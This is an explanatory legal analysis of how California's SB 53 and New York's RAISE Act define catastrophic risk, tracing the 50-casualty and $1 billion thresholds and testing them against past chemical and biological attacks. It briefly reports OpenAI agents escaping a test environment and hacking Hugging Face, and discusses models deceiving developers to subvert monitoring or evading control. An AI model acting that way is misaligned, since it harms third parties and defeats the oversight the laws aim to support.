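# Casualty and dollar thresholds for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

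## What the two laws require and how the definition of catastrophic risk is used

California and New York each have a statute on the safety of the most powerful AI models. California's is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment that made those changes on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, repealed the whole article in the December text and replaced it with a new one, effective 1 January 2027 (New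 York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are disclosure laws. They require AI companies to write down how they handle what both statutes call "catastrophic risk" and to share some of what they find with the public and the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as generating evidence for later policy. It says the law lets companies design their own risk management because they hold most of the technical knowledge, and gives government bodies some means of checking their claims. New York largely adopted the same design. Most of the duties in both laws apply only to dangers that meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

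### Whom the laws cover

Coverage depends on training compute and revenue. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose system that people can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties. They include OpenAI and Anthropic, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists among the companies that must register with New York by 1 January 2027.

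Models below the compute threshold are not covered, however capable they are. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's models at the time, which fell below the threshold although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike California's law, New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at accredited New York universities.

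### The definition, element by element

California and New York define catastrophic risk in the same words. California's definition is in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. New York's is in section 1420 of the General Business Law, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026).

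The definition opens with a "foreseeable and material risk". Neither law defines "foreseeable" or "material" or ties either term to a number. On an ordinary reading, "foreseeable" excludes harm that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, and "material" excludes harm too unlikely to matter. The developer first decides what probability is too low to matter, and a court decides later if there is a dispute.

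The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so the definition covers models that never leave the company's own servers as well as those sold to the public. The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only cause. For example, the risk of a terrorist building a weapon with a model's help still qualifies, even though the terrorist would clearly be responsible for the deaths. New York's text preserves a developer's right to argue that some other person or factor was responsible.

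The definition also requires that either more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or damage to and loss of property exceed $1 billion. An event with exactly 50 casualties and exactly $1 billion in property losses would not qualify. Property may be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of equity does not count.

All of this harm must arise from a single incident involving one of three listed pathways: the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from three sources: information publicly available in much the same form from somewhere other than a foundation model, lawful activity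 of the federal government, and a model combined with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Even good paraphrases of this passage change its meaning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) mentions "more than 50 deaths" but omits serious injuries. Singer and Phillips-Robins write of "economic damages", which is broader than property damage. Mondaq adds a condition about "materially increased catastrophic risk" to the third pathway, though the statute applies it only to one kind of reportable incident. The statutory text is therefore the better source for deciding whether a given harm counts.

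### Severity, risk and capability thresholds

Writers on AI safety use "threshold" to mean three different things, and the two laws treat each differently. For example, a developer might worry that its model could help an amateur make a nerve agent.

A severity threshold is a size of harm. The statutory threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, however likely the attack is. A risk threshold combines a size of harm with a likelihood. Hypothetically, a developer might require that the chance of a nerve-agent attack with more than 50 casualties stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. A capability threshold is a level of ability in the model, such as being able to guide someone with an undergraduate knowledge of chemistry through synthesizing the agent. If testing shows that the model has reached that level, further assessment or stronger safeguards follow, even if nobody has estimated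 casualties or odds.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act fix the severity threshold and leave capability thresholds to the developer. Neither law sets a numeric risk threshold. Both use the words "foreseeable and material" instead, so a developer doesn't have to give a numeric probability for any risk. A company that describes a risk as low, with reasons, and a company that publishes an annual probability with a margin of error may both be in compliance, though they may mean quite different things. One risk team could consider a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of 51 deaths immaterial while another finds it alarming, and neither statute specifies which is right.

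### The duties that depend on the definition

The largest duty requires every large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including mitigations, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. Another subject is "defining and assessing thresholds" for telling whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These are capability thresholds in the sense above, and the developer may set several tiers of them.

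Each company decides where to set its thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that once a company has laid out its methods, the law binds it to them. This gives the framework some force, but it also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because they can be fined for breaking a promise and a vague promise is harder to break. A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it can't loosen its thresholds without disclosing the change.

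New York's wording is a little stricter here. California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. The codified New York provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. The words "in detail" give New York a textual basis for objecting to a thin framework, though how much detail is enough remains to be seen. That question is also open in California, whose law lacks the phrase, and Ziosi counts it among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages these risks for years.

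Second, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third parties took part. A system card (the technical report that usually accompanies a new model) meets the requirement if it contains this information. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

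A large frontier developer must send the state a confidential summary of any catastrophic risk assessment for models it uses internally, by default every three months. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have made such assessments public, but late amendments removed that requirement. California's summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and New York's go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. In California the developer may set another reasonable schedule and notify the state, while in New York the office has to agree to the change. The New York office appears to be keeping to the default so far, since the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the office's guidance specifies quarterly deadlines.

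Both laws also forbid every frontier developer, large or not, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they comply with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances do not violate the ban. The definition therefore matters outside formal filings, because a press release or blog post that plays down a model's danger could be a violation too. Whether it is one could also depend on the details of the definition, since a company that denies any "catastrophic risk" in the statutory sense is denying much less than a casual reader would suppose.

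### Critical safety incidents

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state. The term covers four kinds of event, and the casualty and dollar thresholds matter for only some of them.

| Kind of incident | Harm that must have occurred |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | On the natural reading, harm on the statutory scale: more than 50 people or more than $1 billion |
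| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | None, but the episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Only one of the four types of reportable incident requires mass harm. For stolen weights and loss of control, a single injured person is enough, and the injury need not be serious. Deception of the developer is reportable even if nobody is hurt, but the definition of catastrophic risk still matters, because someone has to judge whether the deception made a catastrophe on the statutory scale materially more likely.

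The list of reportable incidents is still short. Late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Soon after the signing, Singer and Phillips-Robins warned that this high bar would reduce the burden on companies but give governments less information. Within a year, in the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. According to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California's position was that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

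That outcome is unsurprising given the text. An intrusion that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion cannot fall under the first three rows of the table, however alarming it is as a sign of what models can do. The deception category is more arguable, but it concerns techniques that a model uses against its own developer, not break-ins at other companies. OpenAI later asked for SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That test would depend on what the model did, with no minimum number of casualties or dollars.

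California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, while New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both laws require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

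California protects certain employees who report dangers, and the Labor Code provides a separate definition of catastrophic risk for these protections. It has the same figures and pathways as the main definition but uses the term "foundation model" instead of "frontier model". The developer must still be a frontier developer, but the model need not exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. An employee who reports a danger from one of a frontier developer's smaller models can therefore be protected, even though the company's framework and transparency reports need not mention that model. The Labor Code's list of critical safety incidents is also slightly broader, because it includes theft of model weights that damages only property.

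The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the transparency law. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. New York has no counterpart. Its December 2025 text protected employees, contractors and corporate officers, but the March amendment removed that section, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists this among the remaining differences between the states.

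In both states the attorney general enforces the law by suing for civil penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both laws penalize failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework. Both penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaches its duty but faces no fine under them.

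To establish a violation of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, the attorney general would have to show that a company had failed to disclose, report, tell the truth or follow its framework. Neither law makes it a violation to create a catastrophic risk or to release a model that carries one. New York's December text would have prohibited deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", but the March amendment removed both the prohibition and the term. A company whose model contributed to a disaster might well face claims under other laws, which both statutes leave intact.

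The figures in the definition are also harder to revise than the ones that decide who is covered. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's office may recommend changes to any part of the law in its annual reports, which begin in 2028. It may also consider further reporting requirements when it makes rules. Those could conceivably include numeric risk estimates, although nothing in the statute suggests that they will.

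## How the figures were set and changed, 2024 to 2026

The figures of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion came from four bills in two states. The first was California's SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. The California legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. New York's legislature had already passed its first RAISE Act when SB 53 reached a committee hearing in July 2025, so for a while the two states were considering different bills with nearly the same figures.

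| Text | People (death or serious injury) | Money | Limit on adding up harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 ("critical harm") | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million in damage | No single-incident requirement |
| SB 53 as of 8 July 2025 ("catastrophic risk") | More than 100 | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
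| SB 53 with the committee amendments of 16 July 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 | The same, but a fall in the value of equity does not count | A single incident |
| RAISE Act as signed, December 2025 ("critical harm") | 100 or more | At least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property" | No single-incident requirement |
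| RAISE Act as replaced, March 2026 ("catastrophic risk") | More than 50 | The same as SB 53 as enacted | A single incident |

### SB 1047 and the working group

SB 1047 defined critical harm by mass casualties or, in some categories, at least $500 million in damage. The dollar figure applied to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. Harm from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counted only if it included mass casualties. The bill did not define how many casualties counted as mass casualties. It would have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but a developer could not tell whether the ban was about events with 20 deaths or 2,000.

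Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for reasons other than the size of harm it covered. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its 16 July hearing, quotes his veto message at length. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and was not based on evidence about where AI was heading. The quoted passages do not mention the size of harm.

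After the veto, Newsom convened a working group under Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The committee presented SB 53's definition as a response to the group's recommendation that policymakers concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond older technologies such as search engines. That recommendation helps explain some of the definition's other wording, such as the requirement of "expert-level" help with a weapon. It doesn't explain why the line should be at 50, 100 or any other number of victims, since a model could add a great deal of risk of an attack with 30 victims or hardly any risk of one with 3,000.

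The committee's only comment on the size of the figures was that the "high threshold" meant the bill would capture only the most dire situations. That is a reason to set the figures high, but it supports 100 casualties as well as 50, and SB 1047's $500 million as well as the $1 billion that replaced it. The committee's July analysis does not explain why the dollar figure doubled.

In mid-2025, SB 53 and the first RAISE Act both set their thresholds at about 100 casualties and $1 billion. Exactly 100 casualties would have met New York's threshold but not California's. Both bills also used the unusual phrase "rights in money or property", which suggests that one drew on the other or that both drew on a common draft, though this is not stated in either text.

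### The move from 100 to 50

California lowered its casualty figure from 100 to 50 in the committee amendments of 16 July 2025, which Wiener accepted. The committee's July analysis explains most of the amendments. For example, the committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to spare smaller startups, and a 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers because law enforcement could respond faster than the attorney general. The analysis gives no reason for lowering the casualty figure. The change appears only in the marked-up bill text, after a sentence about "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". The summary at the front of the same document still refers to more than 100 deaths.

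The analysis does not identify who proposed the lower number either. It probably wasn't industry, because the trade groups whose letters the committee reproduced wanted a narrower definition, and a lower casualty figure widens it. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, argued for the transparency and reporting duties in its supporting letter but did not mention the figure. Someone on the committee or among the bill's backers may have thought 100 was too high for a law that only requires companies to disclose information, but that is a guess.

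Halving the casualty threshold made qualifying events more likely, by an amount that depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger. It also changed which events a company has to consider when it sets its capability thresholds. For example, an attack on a crowded train carriage might seriously injure 60 people, and a developer working from the 8 July text could have left it out of its assessment of catastrophic risk.

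The same amendments replaced damage to "rights in money or property" with damage to, or loss of, property, and defined property as tangible or intangible. Adding "loss" made it clearer that theft counts, since a thief can take something without damaging it. The committee gave no separate reason for this change. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still used the old phrase in the discussion section of its September analysis, although the summary of the bill in the same document had the new wording.

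### How SB 53 narrowed between July and September

The casualty figure stayed at 50 after July, but much of the surrounding text changed before the legislature passed the bill. The committee's September analysis lists the changes and says they were meant to address opponents' concerns.

Two opposition letters had criticized the definition. One, from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, called it vague and said it lacked clear and objective thresholds. The bill did set thresholds for casualties and dollar damage, but it gave no number for how likely the harm had to be, and neither does the enacted law. The letter also attributed the phrase "materially likely" to the definition, but the 8 July text used "foreseeable and material risk".

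The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), writing with other trade groups, objected that the phrase "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" was contradictory and vastly expanded the bill. The three terms were alternatives, so the phrase wasn't really contradictory, but CalChamber was right that it was broad. A model that defrauded thousands of people over a year might be engaged in one scheme even if no single fraud was large. By 5 September, the words "scheme, or course of conduct" had been deleted. CalChamber's objection was probably the reason, but the September analysis mentions only a general "narrowing and refining" of definitions.

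Other changes closely match requests in CalChamber's letter. CalChamber had asked for a definition that excluded publicly available data, contributions that were not material, and "federation operation", presumably a slip for federal operations. The September text has an exclusion for each. CalChamber also wanted to exclude blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, but it mostly failed, since extortion, theft and cyberattacks all remain in the enacted law.

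CalChamber got a narrower cyber provision in SB 53. The July text covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", and CalChamber complained that existing software could already assist in one. The enacted law covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. The July text would have covered the risk of a criminal gang using a model to write some of the code for a ransomware attack that causes $2 billion in damage. Under the enacted text, the gang's own control of the attack probably takes it outside the definition, unless the model also evaded the control of its developer or user. For cyber risk, this change may well matter more than the move from 100 to 50 casualties, because cyberattacks are more likely to reach the dollar figure than the casualty figure.

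The July amendments would also have made more of the bill depend on the definition. A model reaching one of its developer's danger thresholds for the first time would have been a reportable incident, even if nobody had been hurt. Penalties would have depended partly on whether a violation created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or a catastrophic risk. They would have ranged from $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no such risk to $10 million for a repeated, knowing violation that did. The legislature dropped both provisions. The final law has a lower casualty threshold than the July draft, but it counts fewer kinds of conduct toward that threshold and attaches fewer consequences to crossing it.

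### New York's critical harm test

New York arrived at the same definition after first enacting a different one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, defined critical harm as harm that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or that caused damages of $1 billion or more to rights in money or property. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. The harm also had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The crime had to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and soliciting or aiding such a crime also counted.

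Under the December law, harm that another person inflicted with a model's help counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm through better design, security or safety protocols. These conditions would have applied, for example, to harm caused by a terrorist who used a model to build a weapon.

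The March 2026 replacement, which began as the New York State Senate's S. 8828, replaced the earlier definition with California's. Its opening findings cover transparency, public trust and the need for standardized disclosures, but include no reason for the figures. New York seems to have taken the number 50 from California along with the rest of the passage, and the California committee had not explained where that number came from.

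### What New York gained and lost

The most visible gain is the lower casualty threshold. An attack that kills or seriously injures 70 people in one incident now counts, which it did not under the December law. The new definition also lists a model's evasion of control as a separate pathway, whether or not the model's conduct would be a crime. It drops the three-part rule for harm that another person inflicts. A developer now has to consider whether its activity would "materially contribute" to the harm, which is probably an easier test to meet.

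However, New York now requires a single incident. Three separate attacks with 40 casualties each would have passed the December test, because the total of 120 exceeds 100 and the text did not prevent a developer from adding them together. Under the March text, none of the three qualifies unless they count as one incident. Similarly, an autonomous model's theft of $10 million from each of 150 companies would have passed the December test but now qualifies only if the thefts count as one incident. The new casualty test therefore covers smaller single events than the old one did, but it can exclude several medium-sized events that the old one would have counted together.

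The list of crimes also became shorter. The second branch of the December definition covered arson committed by a model without human oversight, if the damage was large enough. The March text lists murder, assault, extortion and theft, so arson that destroyed a $2 billion factory and hurt nobody would be covered only if it qualified as a cyberattack or an evasion of control.

The larger loss in the March text was the December law's ban on deployments that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The December law also required large developers to put safeguards in place to prevent such a risk. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could also ask a court for an injunction, which gave the state a way to try to stop a release. The March text has no general duty to install safeguards and no provision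 for an injunction.

It is hard to say how much the ban would have achieved, because the law did not define "unreasonable". A developer with a plausible safety case could have argued for years about whether a small chance of 100 deaths was reasonable given a model's benefits. But the ban would have made the severity threshold part of a rule about conduct as well as rules about disclosure.

New York also gave up broader incident reporting. The December law covered theft of model weights, failures of technical controls, and autonomous model behavior that no user had requested, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even when nobody was hurt. An episode like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would arguably have met that test.

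### How the figures could change again

Only the legislatures can change the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds. The July draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, a stronger power than the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The working group had advised that lawmakers should be able to update numerical thresholds and even replace the metrics behind them. It gave this advice when discussing which models and developers a law should cover, and SB 53 follows it only on that question.

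Neither law indexes the $1 billion damage threshold to inflation, so its real value will slowly fall. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, a loss worth about $744 million in today's money will reach $1 billion in ten years, and one worth half a billion will do so in a little under 24. Inflation doesn't affect the casualty threshold, so property damage will gradually become the easier of the two tests to meet. The $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers isn't indexed either, but California's yearly review at least provides a chance to notice the effect of inflation.

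New York's office in the Department of Financial Services has somewhat more discretion, because it can recommend changes to the definition and make rules to implement the law. A rule could not change the figure of 50, since an agency can't rewrite its own statute, but it could perhaps clarify how to count, for example by explaining when several linked attacks are one incident. S. 8828 also lets the office require extra reports, including information collected after a critical safety incident. The list is expressly not exhaustive, so the office might try to collect information about events that fall below the statutory figures.

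Both states also let developers meet their incident-reporting duties through a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. If Congress or a federal agency adopted a reporting rule with a lower casualty figure, either state could designate it, and a developer that opted in would have to follow it. The lower figure would apply only to incident reports, while the frameworks and risk assessments would still use the statutory definition.

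A further bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), would require the state's office to adopt regulations by 1 July 2028 that set minimum standards for frontier AI frameworks, "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to consult academics, developers, the attorney general and civil society, and review the standards every year in light of new science and any incidents. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored both versions of the RAISE Act, introduced the bill on 15 May 2026, and it went to the Committee on Internet and Technology. If the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of 2026, when the session ends, Gounardes will have to introduce it again.

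S. 10456 would not change the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It would restore the word "unreasonable", which New York removed along with the deployment ban, and have the office define it. The office could do that in words, as the existing laws do with "foreseeable and material". It could also set a maximum probability for an event above the severity threshold, a kind of numeric risk threshold that both states have so far avoided.

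## Counting people: more than fifty deaths or serious injuries

As both laws stand, an incident needs at least 51 victims to meet the casualty threshold. The wording is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", which most naturally means the combined total, so 6 deaths and 45 serious injuries are enough. A lawyer could argue for separate counts of deaths and serious injuries, each of which would have to exceed 50 by itself, but that reading is weaker because the legislatures could easily have repeated the number if they had wanted two counts. Each victim counts once, even someone who is seriously injured in an attack and dies a week later.

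A serious injury counts the same as a death. An attack that kills 50 people and injures no one else does not meet this threshold, while one that breaks the arms of 51 people might, depending on what "serious" means. Deaths do not count toward the $1 billion threshold, whatever monetary value a government agency would assign them.

### What "serious injury" could mean

Neither law defines "serious injury". The text of SB 53 in AGORA uses three phrases for injury. The definition of catastrophic risk uses "serious injury", the rules on stolen weights and loss of control use "bodily injury", and the 24-hour reporting rule uses "serious physical injury". Courts often presume that different words in one statute have different meanings, so "serious injury" might cover more than physical harm. But the variation could equally be careless drafting. The bill that the New York State Senate printed in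 January 2026 has the same three phrases in the same places, which suggests copying more than a deliberate choice.

The definition also mentions injury but not illness, which is odd because biological weapons harm people mainly by making them ill. A court would almost certainly treat a severe infection as an injury, since otherwise only the deaths from a biological attack would count toward the casualty threshold. It is less clear how severe an infection or wound must be, and other statutes in the two states set quite different standards.

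California's workplace safety law is the closest in wording. It defines a "serious injury or illness" as one that requires inpatient hospitalization for something other than observation or diagnostic testing, or that results in amputation, the loss of an eye or serious permanent disfigurement (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*). Until 2020, the hospital stay had to last more than 24 hours, according to Nixon Peabody's *California expands Cal/OSHA reporting requirements* (2019).

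California's criminal law has a looser standard. It defines "serious bodily injury" as a serious impairment of physical condition, and the Penal Code's examples include concussion, loss of consciousness and a broken bone. An injury can qualify even if the victim didn't need medical treatment. The state's Supreme Court set out this standard in *In re Cabrera*, in an opinion by Liu (2023), about a man who had knocked another unconscious with a punch.

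The same jury convicted Cabrera of causing serious bodily injury but deadlocked on whether he had caused "great bodily injury", which the Penal Code defines as a significant or substantial physical injury. When the jurors asked what separated a moderate injury from a worse one, the trial judge told them there were no specific definitions. Liu also describes an earlier case in which the victim had permanent nerve damage and a jaw broken in two places that needed screws and plates. The jury in that case found serious but not great bodily injury. A developer assessing catastrophic risk has to make the same judgment about dozens of hypothetical victims, without the medical evidence that the jurors in each of these cases had about one identified victim.

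New York's criminal law is stricter. The New York State Senate's *Definitions of terms of general use in this chapter* (2024) defines a "serious physical injury" as one that creates a substantial risk of death, causes death, or causes lasting harm such as protracted impairment of health. New York Appellate Digest's *Although There Was Evidence the Victim’s Jaw Was Fractured* (2024) reports that a state appeals court reduced an assault conviction because the evidence did not show that a fractured jaw, wired shut for weeks, met that standard. Pain alone might meet it, according to an opinion published by the New York State Courts, but only with evidence that the pain was disabling.

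A broken jaw is on California's criminal list of serious injuries, does not always meet New York's criminal test, and counts under California's workplace law if a hospital has to admit the patient for treatment. These definitions were written for other laws and do not govern SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though a court could borrow from any of them. Hospital admission is probably the most practical test for a risk assessment, because historical accounts of attacks usually record it.

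### Four attacks measured against the threshold

Four well-documented attacks show how much the choice matters. None of them involved AI, so they test only the size of the harm.

On 27 June 1994 the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in a residential area of the city of Matsumoto. The attack poisoned about 600 residents and rescue staff, put 58 in hospital and killed seven, according to *Sarin poisoning in Matsumoto, Japan* (Morita, Yanagisawa and colleagues, 1995). All seven died outside hospital, according to the review *What lessons can we learn from the Japanese sarin attacks?* (2005), so deaths and hospital admissions total 65. If hospital admissions count as serious injuries, the attack exceeds the threshold of fifty, but it would not have met SB 53's earlier threshold of 100.

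However, the workplace definition leaves out patients admitted to a hospital only for observation. If 15 of the 58 were admitted for that reason, the total falls to 50 and the attack no longer qualifies.

New York's criminal standard would reduce the count much further. *Eighteen cases exposed to sarin in Matsumoto, Japan* (Suzuki, Kohno and colleagues, 1997) describes a hospital that saw 46 patients and admitted 18, four of them in critical condition. The same proportion across all 58 admissions would give about 13 critical patients, or 20 casualties including the dead. One hospital is a weak basis for extrapolation. Some patients who were never critical may also have suffered lasting harm, but it would take 31 such patients to bring the total to 51.

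Counts of people injured in the Matsumoto sarin attack range from 58 to 471, depending on who was counting and why, with looser definitions giving higher numbers. *Epidemiological study of sarin poisoning in Matsumoto City, Japan*, a survey of people living or staying near the release site, identified 471 victims. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's official account, *松本サリン事件*, gives eight deaths and about 140 injured, the number the state had certified for victims' benefits by March 2010.

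Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin on 20 March 1995. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) reports 12 deaths, 54 people severely injured, 980 moderately affected and more than 5,000 who sought medical help. This attack also falls short of the threshold on deaths alone, but it easily exceeds it if hospital admissions count as serious injuries. *Sarin Poisoning on Tokyo Subway* (Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues) reports that one hospital, St. Luke's, received five patients in cardiopulmonary or respiratory arrest, two of whom died, and admitted another 106 with mild to moderate symptoms. The attack probably also exceeds the threshold on a strict standard that counts only injuries involving danger to life or lasting damage, since the dead and severely injured total 66, but this assumes that nearly all of the severe cases meet that standard.

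The St. Luke's figures also show a weakness in counting admissions. A hospital with free beds may admit mildly ill people, while an overwhelmed one may send home patients it would normally keep. Admissions could therefore overstate the harm in a small attack and understate it in a very large one.

The two American cases are smaller by this measure. In 1984, followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. About 45 went to hospital, which is about six short of the threshold if each of them counts as seriously injured. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the United States, five of whom died. Even if every infection counts as a serious injury, the total is less than half the required number, so the anthrax attack could qualify only through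 property damage.

| Attack | Deaths alone | Deaths plus hospital admissions | Deaths plus injuries that threatened life or did lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto, 1994 | Fails (7 or 8) | Passes (about 65) | Probably fails (roughly 20) |
| Tokyo, 1995 | Fails (12 to 14) | Passes (more than 100) | Probably passes (about 66) |
| Oregon, 1984 | Fails (0) | Narrowly fails (about 45) | Almost certainly fails |
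| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Fails (5) | Fails (at most 22) | Fails |

None of the four cases meets the threshold on deaths alone, so the result depends on the number of serious injuries, a term the statute doesn't define. At Matsumoto there were about nine casualties for every death. An attack with the same ratio would reach 51 casualties with five or six deaths. A developer that relied on the common paraphrase "more than 50 deaths" would therefore be planning for an attack about nine times as large as the smallest one the statute covers.

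### Psychological, delayed and indirect harm

The phrase "serious injury" is not limited by the words "bodily" or "physical", so it may cover psychological injury. Suppose a model acting without human oversight extorts money from several hundred people by threatening to publish intimate images, and 60 of them develop severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Extortion is on the statutory list, but the casualty test is met only if PTSD counts as a serious injury. A court might well decide that it doesn't, since the phrase follows "death" and the criminal definitions in both states centre on physical harm. But even the definition of serious *bodily* injury in California's Welfare and Institutions Code includes protracted impairment of a "mental faculty" (FindLaw, *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*).

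Counting psychological harm would require a test of severity, such as the one in Japan's benefit scheme for crime victims. Okayama Prefecture's *犯罪被害給付制度* explains that the scheme treats an injury or illness as serious if it needs at least a month of treatment and three days in hospital. For PTSD and other mental illnesses, the scheme replaces the hospital stay with symptoms bad enough to keep the victim from work or school for at least three days. Under a similar rule, six cases of PTSD among the Oregon victims who never went to hospital would have put that attack above the fifty-person threshold.

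Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a time limit that would exclude deaths long after an incident. Kanagawa Prefectural Police's *オウム真理教について*, a briefing on Aum Shinrikyo, lists 13 deaths from the Tokyo attack and adds that another person died in March 2020, 25 years later. A late death like this does not change the total, however, if the victim was already counted as seriously injured.

The difficulty is greater when people seem well at first. A radiological weapon might kill five people in a month and give 100 others cancer over the next 20 years. California's workplace law has a separate category, "serious exposure", for contact with a hazardous substance that creates a realistic possibility of death or serious harm later. SB 53 has no such category. This may not matter much for a forecast, because a developer can include future cancers in its estimate. It matters more for reporting an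 incident, because it may be years before anyone knows that the number of victims has passed 50.

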